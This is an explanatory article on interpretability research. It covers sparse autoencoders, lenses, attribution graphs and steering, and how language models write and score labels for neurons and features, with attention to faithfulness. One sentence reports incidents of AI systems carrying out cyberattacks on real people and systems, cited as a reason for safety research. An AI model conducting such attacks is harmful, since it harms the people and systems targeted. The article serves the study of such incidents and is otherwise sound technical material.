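# Language models that explain interpretability results, and how faithful their explanations are

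## Interpretability results and the language models that put them into words

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that examines the inside of neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, contains far too many numbers for anyone to read. Interpretability tools reduce these numbers to something smaller, such as a few text snippets, a ranked list of words or a diagram. Researchers increasingly use another language model to describe these results in ordinary sentences. The model under study is the *subject model*, and the model that writes the sentences is the *explainer*. An explainer's sentences can be fluent but wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduced one kind of explainer, reports that it sometimes invents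 details that appear nowhere in the subject model's text.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It computes this prediction in a series of steps called layers, and large models have dozens of them. At each token's position, the model maintains a vector, or long list of numbers, that researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. Within a layer, an attention block moves information between positions, so the position of "it" can pick up information about the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then processes each position separately.

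At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token, but by the last layer it holds a prediction of the next one. Multiplying the final vector by the unembedding matrix, a fixed table of numbers, turns this prediction into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, with higher scores for more likely tokens.

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. Suppose a subject model continues the prompt "The river that flows through the capital of Hungary is the" with "Danube". It may have first identified the capital as Budapest and then identified the river there, or it may have memorised a shortcut. The activation for "Hungary" at layer 20 might begin 0.83, −1.12, 0.07, 2.40 and continue for several thousand more numbers, and nobody could tell from reading them which happened. Each tool below reveals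 part of the answer. All the outputs for the Hungary prompt are made up.

### What the tools return

The oldest unit of study is the neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it as a single computational unit in the middle of an MLP block, whose output is one number. The larger that number, the more strongly the neuron pushes the residual stream in a fixed direction of its own. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the subject model and keep the snippets on which the neuron's value was highest. For one neuron that is active on the Hungary prompt, the top of the list might look like this, with the strongest token in bold:

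- 9.1: … took the ferry from **Buda** to Pest …
- 8.7: … Minneapolis and **Saint** Paul share an airport …
- 8.4: … found the left **shoe** but not the right …

The neuron may respond to cities that face each other across a river, in which case its response to the shoe is an accident. Or it may instead respond to one member of any pair. More snippets would help, but someone would still have to look at them and think of pairs.

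Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In the best-known early example, a neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is superposition. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises it, a model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions. The features therefore overlap, and a single neuron helps represent many of them.

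Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to pull the overlapping features apart. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE does so under a restriction: it has to rewrite each activation as a sum of only a few directions out of a very large dictionary. For an activation $h$, it computes a list of strengths $z$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation as

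$$\hat{h} = b + Dz,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector and each column of $D$ is the direction of one *feature*. Take a toy activation of three numbers, (1.6, 0.5, 1.5), with $b$ at zero, and two features that point in the directions (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). At strengths of 1.5 and 0.5 they add up to (1.5, 0.5, 1.5). The missing 0.1 in the first place is reconstruction error, a part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Real dictionaries are much bigger. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with SAEs of up to 131,000 features on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and fewer than 60 features in their SAEs were active at a time.

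Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the usual training objective, which rewards a close reconstruction and few active features. It contains nothing about meaning. A finished dictionary is therefore a list of numbered directions without names, and researchers have to work out what each one stands for. They collect top-activating snippets, as they do for neurons, and often add the feature's promoted tokens, the ones whose scores go up when the feature is active. The snippets bear on what sets the feature off and the promoted tokens on what it does to the output. Feature 48113 might come with these:

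- 6.2: … a waltz by **Strauss** …
- 5.9: … paprika, sour cream and **noodles** …
- 5.8: … until the two **crowns** separated in 1918 …
- Promoted tokens: "Vienna", "Habsburg", "Danube", "sch", "empire"

Someone who knows a little European history would probably label this "Austria-Hungary". The fragment "sch" leaves some doubt, since the feature could have as much to do with German spelling as with the empire.

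Researchers now disagree about whether neurons need untangling at all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. His preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, put the share with one main job at roughly 90%. The two figures come from different measures, and Cammarata says the newer one depends on how far one goes into weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is active on questions about password cracking and about the author of a Gospel. It adds the token "John" both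 times, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. If these findings hold, researchers could often do without the SAE, but they would still need to put into words what each neuron does.

A *lens* applies a fixed map to an intermediate activation and produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, roughly the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output. It doesn't need a dictionary of features. At the word "Hungary" in layer 20, the list might be "river", "Budapest", "bank", "Danube", "Europe". These are real words, so they are easier to read than a numbered feature, but the list doesn't show how they relate to each other. "Bank" could mean a riverbank or a financial institution, and the model may have used Budapest to get to the Danube or merely represented both.

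Real lists leave the same gap between the words and their interpretation. In *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect deeply, and the lens turned up "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper interprets this to mean that the model was keeping track of its progress. That interpretation is sensible, but the lens supplied only the two words and a position for each.

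Snippets and token lists describe one component or one moment. An *attribution graph* links many of them. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active on it and the output, and each edge carries an estimate of how much one node contributed to another. Neurons can take the place of SAE features as nodes, as they do in the method of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A small piece of a graph for the Hungary prompt, written out as a table:

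| From | To | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| token "Hungary" | feature 48113 | 0.41 |
| token "capital" | feature 9027 | 0.33 |
| feature 48113 | feature 20771 | 0.27 |
| feature 9027 | feature 20771 | 0.22 |
| feature 20771 | output "Danube" | 0.38 |
| reconstruction error | output "Danube" | 0.19 |

If feature 20771 stands for Budapest, the graph suggests that the model computed the capital first and then the river. If it stands for rivers of Central Europe, the model may not have used Budapest at all. The numbers are the same in both cases, so the interpretation depends on how someone names that one feature. No name covers the contribution in the last row. Even with good names, the edges are only candidates, and Lamsiyah and colleagues hold that a claim about a circuit also requires tests of the dependencies it proposes.

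One such test is *steering*, in which researchers replace the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs and see how the output changes. Here $v$ is a chosen vector, such as a feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. On the Hungary prompt, steering with some vector might leave "Danube" unchanged at strength 4, replace it with "Vltava" at strength 8, and produce "river river the" at strength 16. The Vltava flows through Prague, so the vector could stand for Prague or for Czech things in general, or it could simply raise the score of the word "Vltava". The output at strength 16 probably means only that the steering was too strong.

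In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) steered Claude Opus 4.6 as it finished a couplet whose second line would normally end in "rabbit", using a vector meant to replace the rabbit with a mouse. It worked about half the time, and one of the odder completions was "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A steering result is good evidence that the added vector has an effect, but it leaves open what the model would have done with its own, unedited activation.

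### Why language models do the wording

One reason for using language models is that SAEs can have millions of features, too many to label by hand. At one minute each, a million features would take a person more than eight years of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million descriptions at $200 with Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer. That covers only writing the descriptions, and it includes descriptions of features that have no useful short description.

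The other reason is that many of the people who now want answers are not trained researchers, and a table of feature numbers would not help them. Anthropic describes the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) gives incidents of unwanted behaviour by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, as a reason for his team's turn towards present-day safety work. He writes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and he sees a growing need for "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment".

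The public can also use some of these tools. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the insides of models, offers one that translates activations so that visitors can read a model's "internal thoughts in plain English". These visitors are unlikely to examine the activations themselves, and most could not interpret them, so they depend on the explainer more than the researchers who built it do.

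### Labellers, verbalizers and agents

Explainers differ in what they have in front of them when they write, and this limits what they can get right.

A *labeller* receives text snippets marked to show where a neuron or feature was active and how strongly, and writes a short description, the *label*. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe how a team at OpenAI used GPT-4 in 2023 to label neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. For the neuron that fired on Buda, Saint Paul and the left shoe, a labeller might write "one member of a pair". Lamsiyah and colleagues call this kind of description a hypothesis because it is meant to hold for texts that the labeller never received. Another language model, the scorer, can test the label by using it to predict where the neuron will be active.

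A *verbalizer* receives the activation itself. Researchers insert the vector into the verbalizer's prompt where a word would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description of that vector, which comes from one token in one text. For "Hungary" in the river prompt, it might write "A question about a river in a capital city, probably Budapest; the answer is likely the Danube." The verbalizer does not receive the river prompt, so anything it writes about rivers comes either from the vector or from general associations with Hungary that it learned in training. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a type of verbalizer that Anthropic introduced, a second model then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Some systems fall between labeller and verbalizer. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts the direction of an SAE feature instead of an activation,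 so its explainer produces a label without any snippets.

An *assistant* or *agent* starts from a question, chooses and runs tools, looks at the results, may run more, and writes up what it found. Atkinson and Feucht also describe MAIA, an early agent for image models. It could generate and edit images, measure how a neuron responded, and use the result to plan its next experiment. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used a Claude agent to pick out neurons for safety work based on their top-activating passages, lens readouts and automated descriptions. A language model also writes those descriptions, and an agent that relies on a wrong one can report the mistake as a finding.

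## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the people who read it, and *faithful* if it is accurate about what it claims to describe. The label "Austria-Hungary" for feature 48113 is plausible to anyone who knows what Strauss, paprika and the two crowns have in common, but it may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers often confuse the two. They define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Their example of plausibility without faithfulness is a text generator trained on explanations people have written. It learns which reasons people accept, but nothing in its training connects those reasons to the model's decision. They also imagine a judge who consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will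 reoffend. They think an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case here, because a judge who believes it makes a mistake with legal consequences.

People can't tell whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning unless they already understand the model, so Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure only plausibility. They also reject users' success at a task as evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a system highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will trust the answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

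*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a more practical definition, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs. The observer sees the model's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The random highlights would help little here, because the observer has to predict the answer itself rather than whether it will be right. But an explanation could pass this test by describing a regularity in the model's answers while being wrong about how the model produces them. Whether such an explanation counts as faithful depends on what it claims to describe.

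### Four things an explanation can be faithful to

An explanation of an interpretability result can be faithful to the evidence the explainer received, to a component's activity over all inputs, to that component's effect on the output, or to what the subject model represents or computes on a particular input.

Faithfulness to the evidence is the easiest kind to check. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for finding bad labels, uses the word in roughly this sense: a feature is well explained if its labels capture the pattern that its activating snippets share. Labels sometimes fail even this test. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, looked up a feature that is active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth", from the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*. Its automatic label was about physical actions and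 states that involve force or effort, but its top snippets included "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", which take almost no effort. Grindrod thinks the feature is active on verbs that go with body parts, which would also fit the phrase from *Moby-Dick*.

A label can fit every snippet and still misdescribe the component's activity over all inputs. Suppose an explainer receives these snippets from a news archive, all for one invented feature:

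- … the judge **overruled** the objection …
- … an appeal court **upheld** the sentence …
- … the magistrate **dismissed** both charges …

Suppose an explainer model sees snippets about court rulings that activate a feature, and labels the feature "court rulings". On other text, the feature is just as active when an umpire reverses a call or an editor rejects a manuscript, so it responds to official decisions of any kind. The label fits the snippets but is false as a description of when the feature is active. *FADE* (Puri, Jain et al., 2025) gives a real case in which the label was too broad. The feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "two wins under her belt", but its label was "belt". That label roughly fits the snippets, but texts that a language model wrote to match it did not activate the feature strongly.

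A label can also be right about when a feature is active but wrong about how the feature affects the output. For example, a feature might be active on every word inside round brackets and nowhere else, so the label "text inside brackets" would describe its activity perfectly. But if the feature mainly raises the score of the closing bracket token, turning it up makes the model write a closing bracket rather than an aside. Puri and colleagues use "faithfulness" only for how well a label describes this effect, which they measure by steering with the feature and checking whether the labelled concept turns up more often in the model's text. The bracket label would score badly on their measure and well on Kim and colleagues'.

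Claims about what the model represents or computes on a particular input are the hardest to establish. If an explainer reports that the model reached "Danube" by way of Budapest, but the model used a memorised shortcut, the explanation matches the output but gets the steps wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a match in outputs *behavioural faithfulness* and a match in internal steps *explanatory faithfulness*. They formally define an explanation as an algorithm that gives an intermediate state $s_i$ for each layer $i$. It is explanatorily faithful over a range of inputs to the extent that these states closely match the model's actual activations $x_i$. A one-line label falls far short of specifying these states, so it can be at most one part of an explanation that does.

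*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that usage hasn't settled because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that may capture different aspects of faithfulness. SAE features have the same problem, since they come without a correct label to compare with. Kim and colleagues note that different explainers often contradict each other about the same feature and that two metrics can disagree about the same label. Both metrics may still be sound, because one may test the label against the feature's activity and the other against its effect.

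### From fitting the snippets to explaining the behaviour

It is easy to slide from one of these targets to another. The usual reasoning goes like this:

1. The label fits the snippets.
2. So it describes when the feature is active.
3. So it describes what the feature represents.
4. So it explains the model's behaviour.

Each "so" needs a premise that the snippets don't supply.

Anyone who infers a feature's activity from its top-activating snippets has to assume that the snippets resemble the rest of that activity. But these snippets show only the strongest cases, and they all come from whatever text the researchers happened to run. One also has to assume that no other label fits equally well. "Austria-Hungary" suits the snippets for feature 48113, but so does "Central European culture", and only new text could distinguish between them. Exceptions are especially easy to miss. Grindrod describes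 a known fault of SAEs called *feature absorption*. Because SAEs are trained to keep few features active, a dictionary with a separate feature for the name "Lily" may have another that is active on all women's names except "Lily". The top snippets for that second feature would not include "Lily", but hardly anyone would notice its absence.

Inferring what a feature represents from when it is active assumes that the feature stands for whatever activates it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* connects this assumption to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a feature is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso, it could stand for Texas, for those three cities as a group, or for large cities in the southern United States. A prompt about Atlanta would help decide between some of these, but no amount of text can separate two things that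 always occur together.

This step also assumes that the feature is a meaningful unit, which a good reconstruction doesn't show. Grindrod compares reconstruction to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper, cutting each sheet into ten columns, and recombining the strips. We could rebuild many words this way, but we would learn nothing about the words' meanings from a strip they share. He does accept that interpretable features are suggestive evidence of something more.

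Finally, the feature explains behaviour only if it contributed enough to the output in question to matter. A feature for French text will be active throughout a medical question in French, but it may have nothing to do with a wrong dose in the answer. No step in this chain requires checking the feature's effect on the output, so a label also needs a causal test such as steering.

Errors of this kind can build on each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, describes a loop in which the choice of dataset biases the SAE's dictionary, people read too much into the features, strong claims pass weak validation, and those claims influence the choice of the next dataset.

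### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Inferring a neuron's activity from the text snippets that activate it most can go badly wrong. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports that the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, differed between datasets even though the model was the same. On questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would have been a natural label. On Wikipedia text, they all began with a date. On novels, they described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

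To find out how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from the Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text and the novels through BERT. For each sentence, they took a final-layer activation that summarizes the whole sentence and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron. These are not the MLP neurons that researchers usually label today. They collected the ten sentences with the highest values for a randomly chosen neuron. As controls, they did the same for random directions in activation space and drew sets of ten sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random.

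| Origin of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random sentences rarely convinced both annotators that there was a pattern, so the annotators weren't just seeing patterns everywhere. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. This is arguably a bigger problem for labelling than the changing patterns, because it means a convincing set of snippets is no evidence that the researchers have picked out a special unit.

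The datasets are part of the explanation. Each occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. The sentences furthest along any direction will therefore be of a different kind in each dataset. Neighbouring sentences in activation space also tend to be similar, so the top ten sentences can share a topic even when the direction doesn't represent one. The annotators probably imagined some patterns too, since the six of them ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 reported patterns per direction.

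The dataset that activates a neuron most strongly is not a reliable guide to what the neuron is for. In 38% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped, so neither dataset clearly activated the neuron more strongly. Even when one did, a label based on it would misdescribe the neuron's activity on the other.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions that were consistent across datasets. For 23% to 30% of the pairs of words and neurons within a single dataset, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's value increased. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce. BERT therefore seems to have some directions with a stable meaning, but the top sentences from one dataset are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues advise testing every interpretation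 on several datasets.

The illusion may be weaker for current labels. Researchers choose MLP neurons and SAE features because they expect them to be more meaningful than random directions, whereas BERT's summary numbers were not. The BERT study also had few annotated sets. Still, SAE training doesn't guarantee that a feature's snippets from one collection are typical of its activity elsewhere, so the advice applies to features too.

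### Judging explanations by more than accuracy

Testing on more data won't always settle which explanation to prefer. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) begin with two research groups whose explanations of the same model both seemed valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. They suggest choosing between explanations by their *explanatory virtues*, properties that philosophers of science have treated as signs of truth. Accuracy, or how well an explanation fits the data available when it was proposed, is only one of them. The three they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness (how well the explanation predicts data that wasn't available then) and being hard to vary.

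An explanation needs to be more than accurate. A list of every calculation the network performed to produce an answer would be completely accurate, but it would help nobody because it would be as complex as the network itself.

An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the score

$$hv(E) = \log \mathrm{Acc}(E) - k(E),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(E)$ is the probability of the observed data if explanation $E$ is true, and $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Take the neuron that was active on Buda, Saint Paul and a left shoe, with invented numbers and logarithms to base 2. Suppose the label "cities that face each other across a river" has a complexity of 20 bits and gives the snippets a probability of 1/16. Its score is −4 − 20 = −24. Adding "and left shoes" raises the probability to 1/4 but costs another 8 bits, for a score of −2 − 28 = −30. The patched label is more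 accurate and has a worse score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect that SAE explanations are too easy to vary. Some features help to rebuild an activation but barely affect the model's output, so their strengths are effectively free parameters, and researchers can always enlarge the dictionary.

The framework still relies partly on accuracy, since fruitfulness is accuracy on new data, and a "song titles" label for neuron 221 would have failed that test. Simplicity is the more debatable addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that how to measure it for explanations of neural networks is an open question. They also treat it as a conjecture that what networks learn is simple enough for people to understand, and preferring simple explanations makes sense only if that is true. Some neurons respond to two unrelated things. If the neuron in the example is one of them, the label that includes shoes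 is correct, but the wrong label gets the better score.

A short label can't be expected to be completely accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation only approximates the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. Critics can nearly always find a counterexample, and if one were enough to disqualify a method, no method would count as faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for a graded notion that would let researchers describe an explanation as "sufficiently faithful" for a given use, perhaps only for some tasks or some kinds of input. For example, the label "women's names", for the feature that skips "Lily", is accurate enough for someone who wants to find passages about women, but a hospital that relied on the feature to check its published records for patients' names would miss every patient named Lily.

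## How language models label neurons and features, and how the labels are scored

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then grade the labels for accuracy. Many later labelling systems are variations on this procedure.

### Explain, simulate and score

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 MLP neurons each, or 307,200 in total. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the steps for each neuron:

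1. **Collect activations.** Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL, record the neuron's activation on every token, and keep the five excerpts with the highest values.
2. **Explain.** Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens with an activation next to each, and have it write a short label.
3. **Simulate.** Give GPT-4 the label and some new excerpts, this time without activations, and have it predict the neuron's activation on every token.
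4. **Score.** Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

In the third step, GPT-4 acts as the scorer, which Bills and colleagues call the simulator. It predicts activations on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the numbers on this scale, weighted by the probability the simulator gives to each (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). For example, if it gives 8 a probability of 0.5, 10 a probability of 0.3 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the predicted activation is 7.

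The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(s_i - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}},$$

where $a_i$ is the true activation on token $i$, $s_i$ is the simulated one, and the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and 0 means that there is no linear relationship between them. Only the pattern matters, so doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged.

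Take an invented neuron that responds to royalty, with the label "male rulers":

| | Then | the | king | thanked | his | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted from the label | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Both rows average 2. The numerator is 56, and the two sums of squares are 56 and 80, so $r = 56/\sqrt{56 \times 80} \approx 0.84$. That is a very good score for a label that missed "queen", one of the two active tokens. "King" alone contributes 48 of the 56, because a correlation depends mostly on the largest values.

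The score also depends on which excerpts are used. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts might contain no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which use a mix of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. The random excerpts lower the scores of labels that are too broad, because the simulator predicts activity where there is none.

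Correlation was a substitute for a more expensive measure that Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. In *ablation scoring*, researchers replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL is running, and measure how far its next-token predictions move. They compare this with the shift they get from fixing the neuron at its average value:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{shift with simulated activations}}{\text{shift with the average activation}}.$$

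A label scores 1 if replacing the real activations with the simulated ones leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if this does no better than replacing them with their average. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation between simulated and real activations was a reasonable substitute for this score. They also checked that people preferred the labels with higher scores, since GPT-4 might be writing labels that only GPT-4 could use.

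### What the first labels scored

OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". The vast majority of labels scored poorly, with an average of 0.151 according to Choi and colleagues. People wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. Scores were lower in the deeper layers of GPT-2 XL and much lower for larger subject models.

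A low score can mean either that the explainer failed or that the neuron has no short accurate label because it responds to several unrelated things. To distinguish these cases, Bills and colleagues looked for directions in activation space that were easier to label than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it and simulate its activations, and then adjusted the direction to correlate better with the simulation. After they repeated this many times in layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. So GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels when there was something simple to describe. But the procedure selected the directions for their scores, so GPT-2 XL may not use them.

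These figures come from a 2023 explainer and a subject model that was already small at the time. Researchers have since changed what they label, how they test the labels and how they train the explainer.

### Cheaper tests of a label

Simulation is expensive because the scorer has to predict the activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of testing labels for 100,000 SAE features on 100 snippets each. With Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, it would be $3,600 even if the model predicted a whole snippet's activations in one pass. That shortcut requires token probabilities, which the providers of the best closed models don't release. Without it, the cost would be $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

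Paulo and colleagues also criticized simulation because it was usually run only on text where the feature was active, which for an SAE feature is less than 0.01% of all contexts. They proposed treating a label as a classifier instead, and judging it by how well a scorer can use it to tell snippets that activate the feature from those that don't.

In *detection*, the scorer receives the label and five snippets, and marks each snippet 1 if it should activate the feature and 0 if it shouldn't. It doesn't have to find the active word. One example in the scorer's prompt uses the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". A snippet about the Patriots' tight end Rob Gronkowski gets a 1, and one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings* gets a 0.

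*Fuzzing* tests whether the label picks out the right words. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked and judges whether all the marked tokens fit the label. A snippet about offensive line coaches gets a 0 if the marked tokens are "about" and "men", even though its topic is American football.

*Surprisal* uses a language model's own predictions and doesn't require it to answer a question. The scorer calculates the probability of a snippet $x$ twice, once after reading the label $z$ and once after a default label $\tilde{z}$, "Various unrelated sentences". The label's information value for that snippet is

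$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z}).$$

If the log-probability of a snippet is −50 with the default label and −44 with the real one, the information value is 6. The final score is the probability that a random activating snippet has a higher information value than a random non-activating one, so guessing gives 0.5.

*Embedding* scoring treats the label as a search query. A small model with 400 million parameters turns the label and every snippet into vectors, with similar vectors for texts with related meanings. The label scores well if its vector is closer to those of the activating snippets than to those of the non-activating ones. This test uses by far the least compute.

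Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 labels. They also had people rate how well 81 labels described the activity in particular snippets, on a four-point scale. The correlations in the table are Spearman correlations, which compare how two measures rank the labels:

| Score | What the scorer predicts or compares | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with human ratings |
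|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Activation on every token | $3,600 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are right | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Whether the snippet activates the feature | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Probability of the snippet given the label | – | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Similarity of snippet and label | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing scores agree best with human ratings, and fuzzing costs less than a fifth as much as simulation. The agreement may be partly because the two tasks are similar, since the top human rating was for labels that describe which tokens are active. Surprisal and embedding scores agree closely with each other (0.79) and much less with simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues suggest using embedding scores to separate bad labels from good ones quickly, and fuzzing and detection for the real assessment.

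Disagreements between the scores can reveal what is wrong with a label. The label for one feature in Gemma 2 9B, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer could recognise the right kind of verb when it was marked, but almost any sentence contains such a verb, so the label didn't help it pick out the sentences that activate the feature. Another label, which described web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing because marked web addresses are easy to tell from other marked text. It scored only 0.19 on simulation because it doesn't specify which part of the address activates the feature.

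All these scores concern the text that activates a feature. *Intervention scoring* concerns what the feature does to the output, and it uses a separate label that the explainer writes from the tokens the feature promotes. Paulo and colleagues had the subject model continue a prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once while they steered it with the feature. The scorer then read each continuation, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and calculated the probability of the label as the next words. The score is the average increase in the label's log-probability:

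$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big].$$

The comparison is fair only if the features are steered equally hard. Steering hard enough would make the model repeat one word over and over, which is easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each feature's strength until it changed the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount. Intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated with fuzzing scores. One feature scored only 0.6 on detection because the text that activates it follows no simple pattern, but its effect was easy to describe because it makes the model write words related to reputation.

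### SAEBench and Neuronpedia

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, use a small version of detection to grade whole SAEs. It is one of eight measures in their benchmark, and it takes about nine minutes for an SAE with 16,000 features. For each of 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, first writes a label based on snippets with the active tokens marked. It then receives the label and a shuffled test set of 14 unmarked sequences:

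- two on which the feature is most active
- two drawn from the rest of its activity, with stronger activations more likely to be picked
- ten drawn at random from the remaining text

The model predicts which sequences activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. For example, a label with 12 correct predictions out of 14 scores 0.86. The random sequences rarely activate the feature, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get about 0.71. The benchmark's score for an SAE is weak evidence about any single label, and a high score doesn't prove that training found meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports scores of 0.87 for random baselines and 0.90 for trained SAEs.

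Visitors to Neuronpedia can compare SAEBench results for hundreds of SAEs and look up labels for individual features. Paulo and colleagues released their labels for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in collaboration with the site. According to *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Neuronpedia's default labels come from GPT-4o-mini. The site also offers labels by stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

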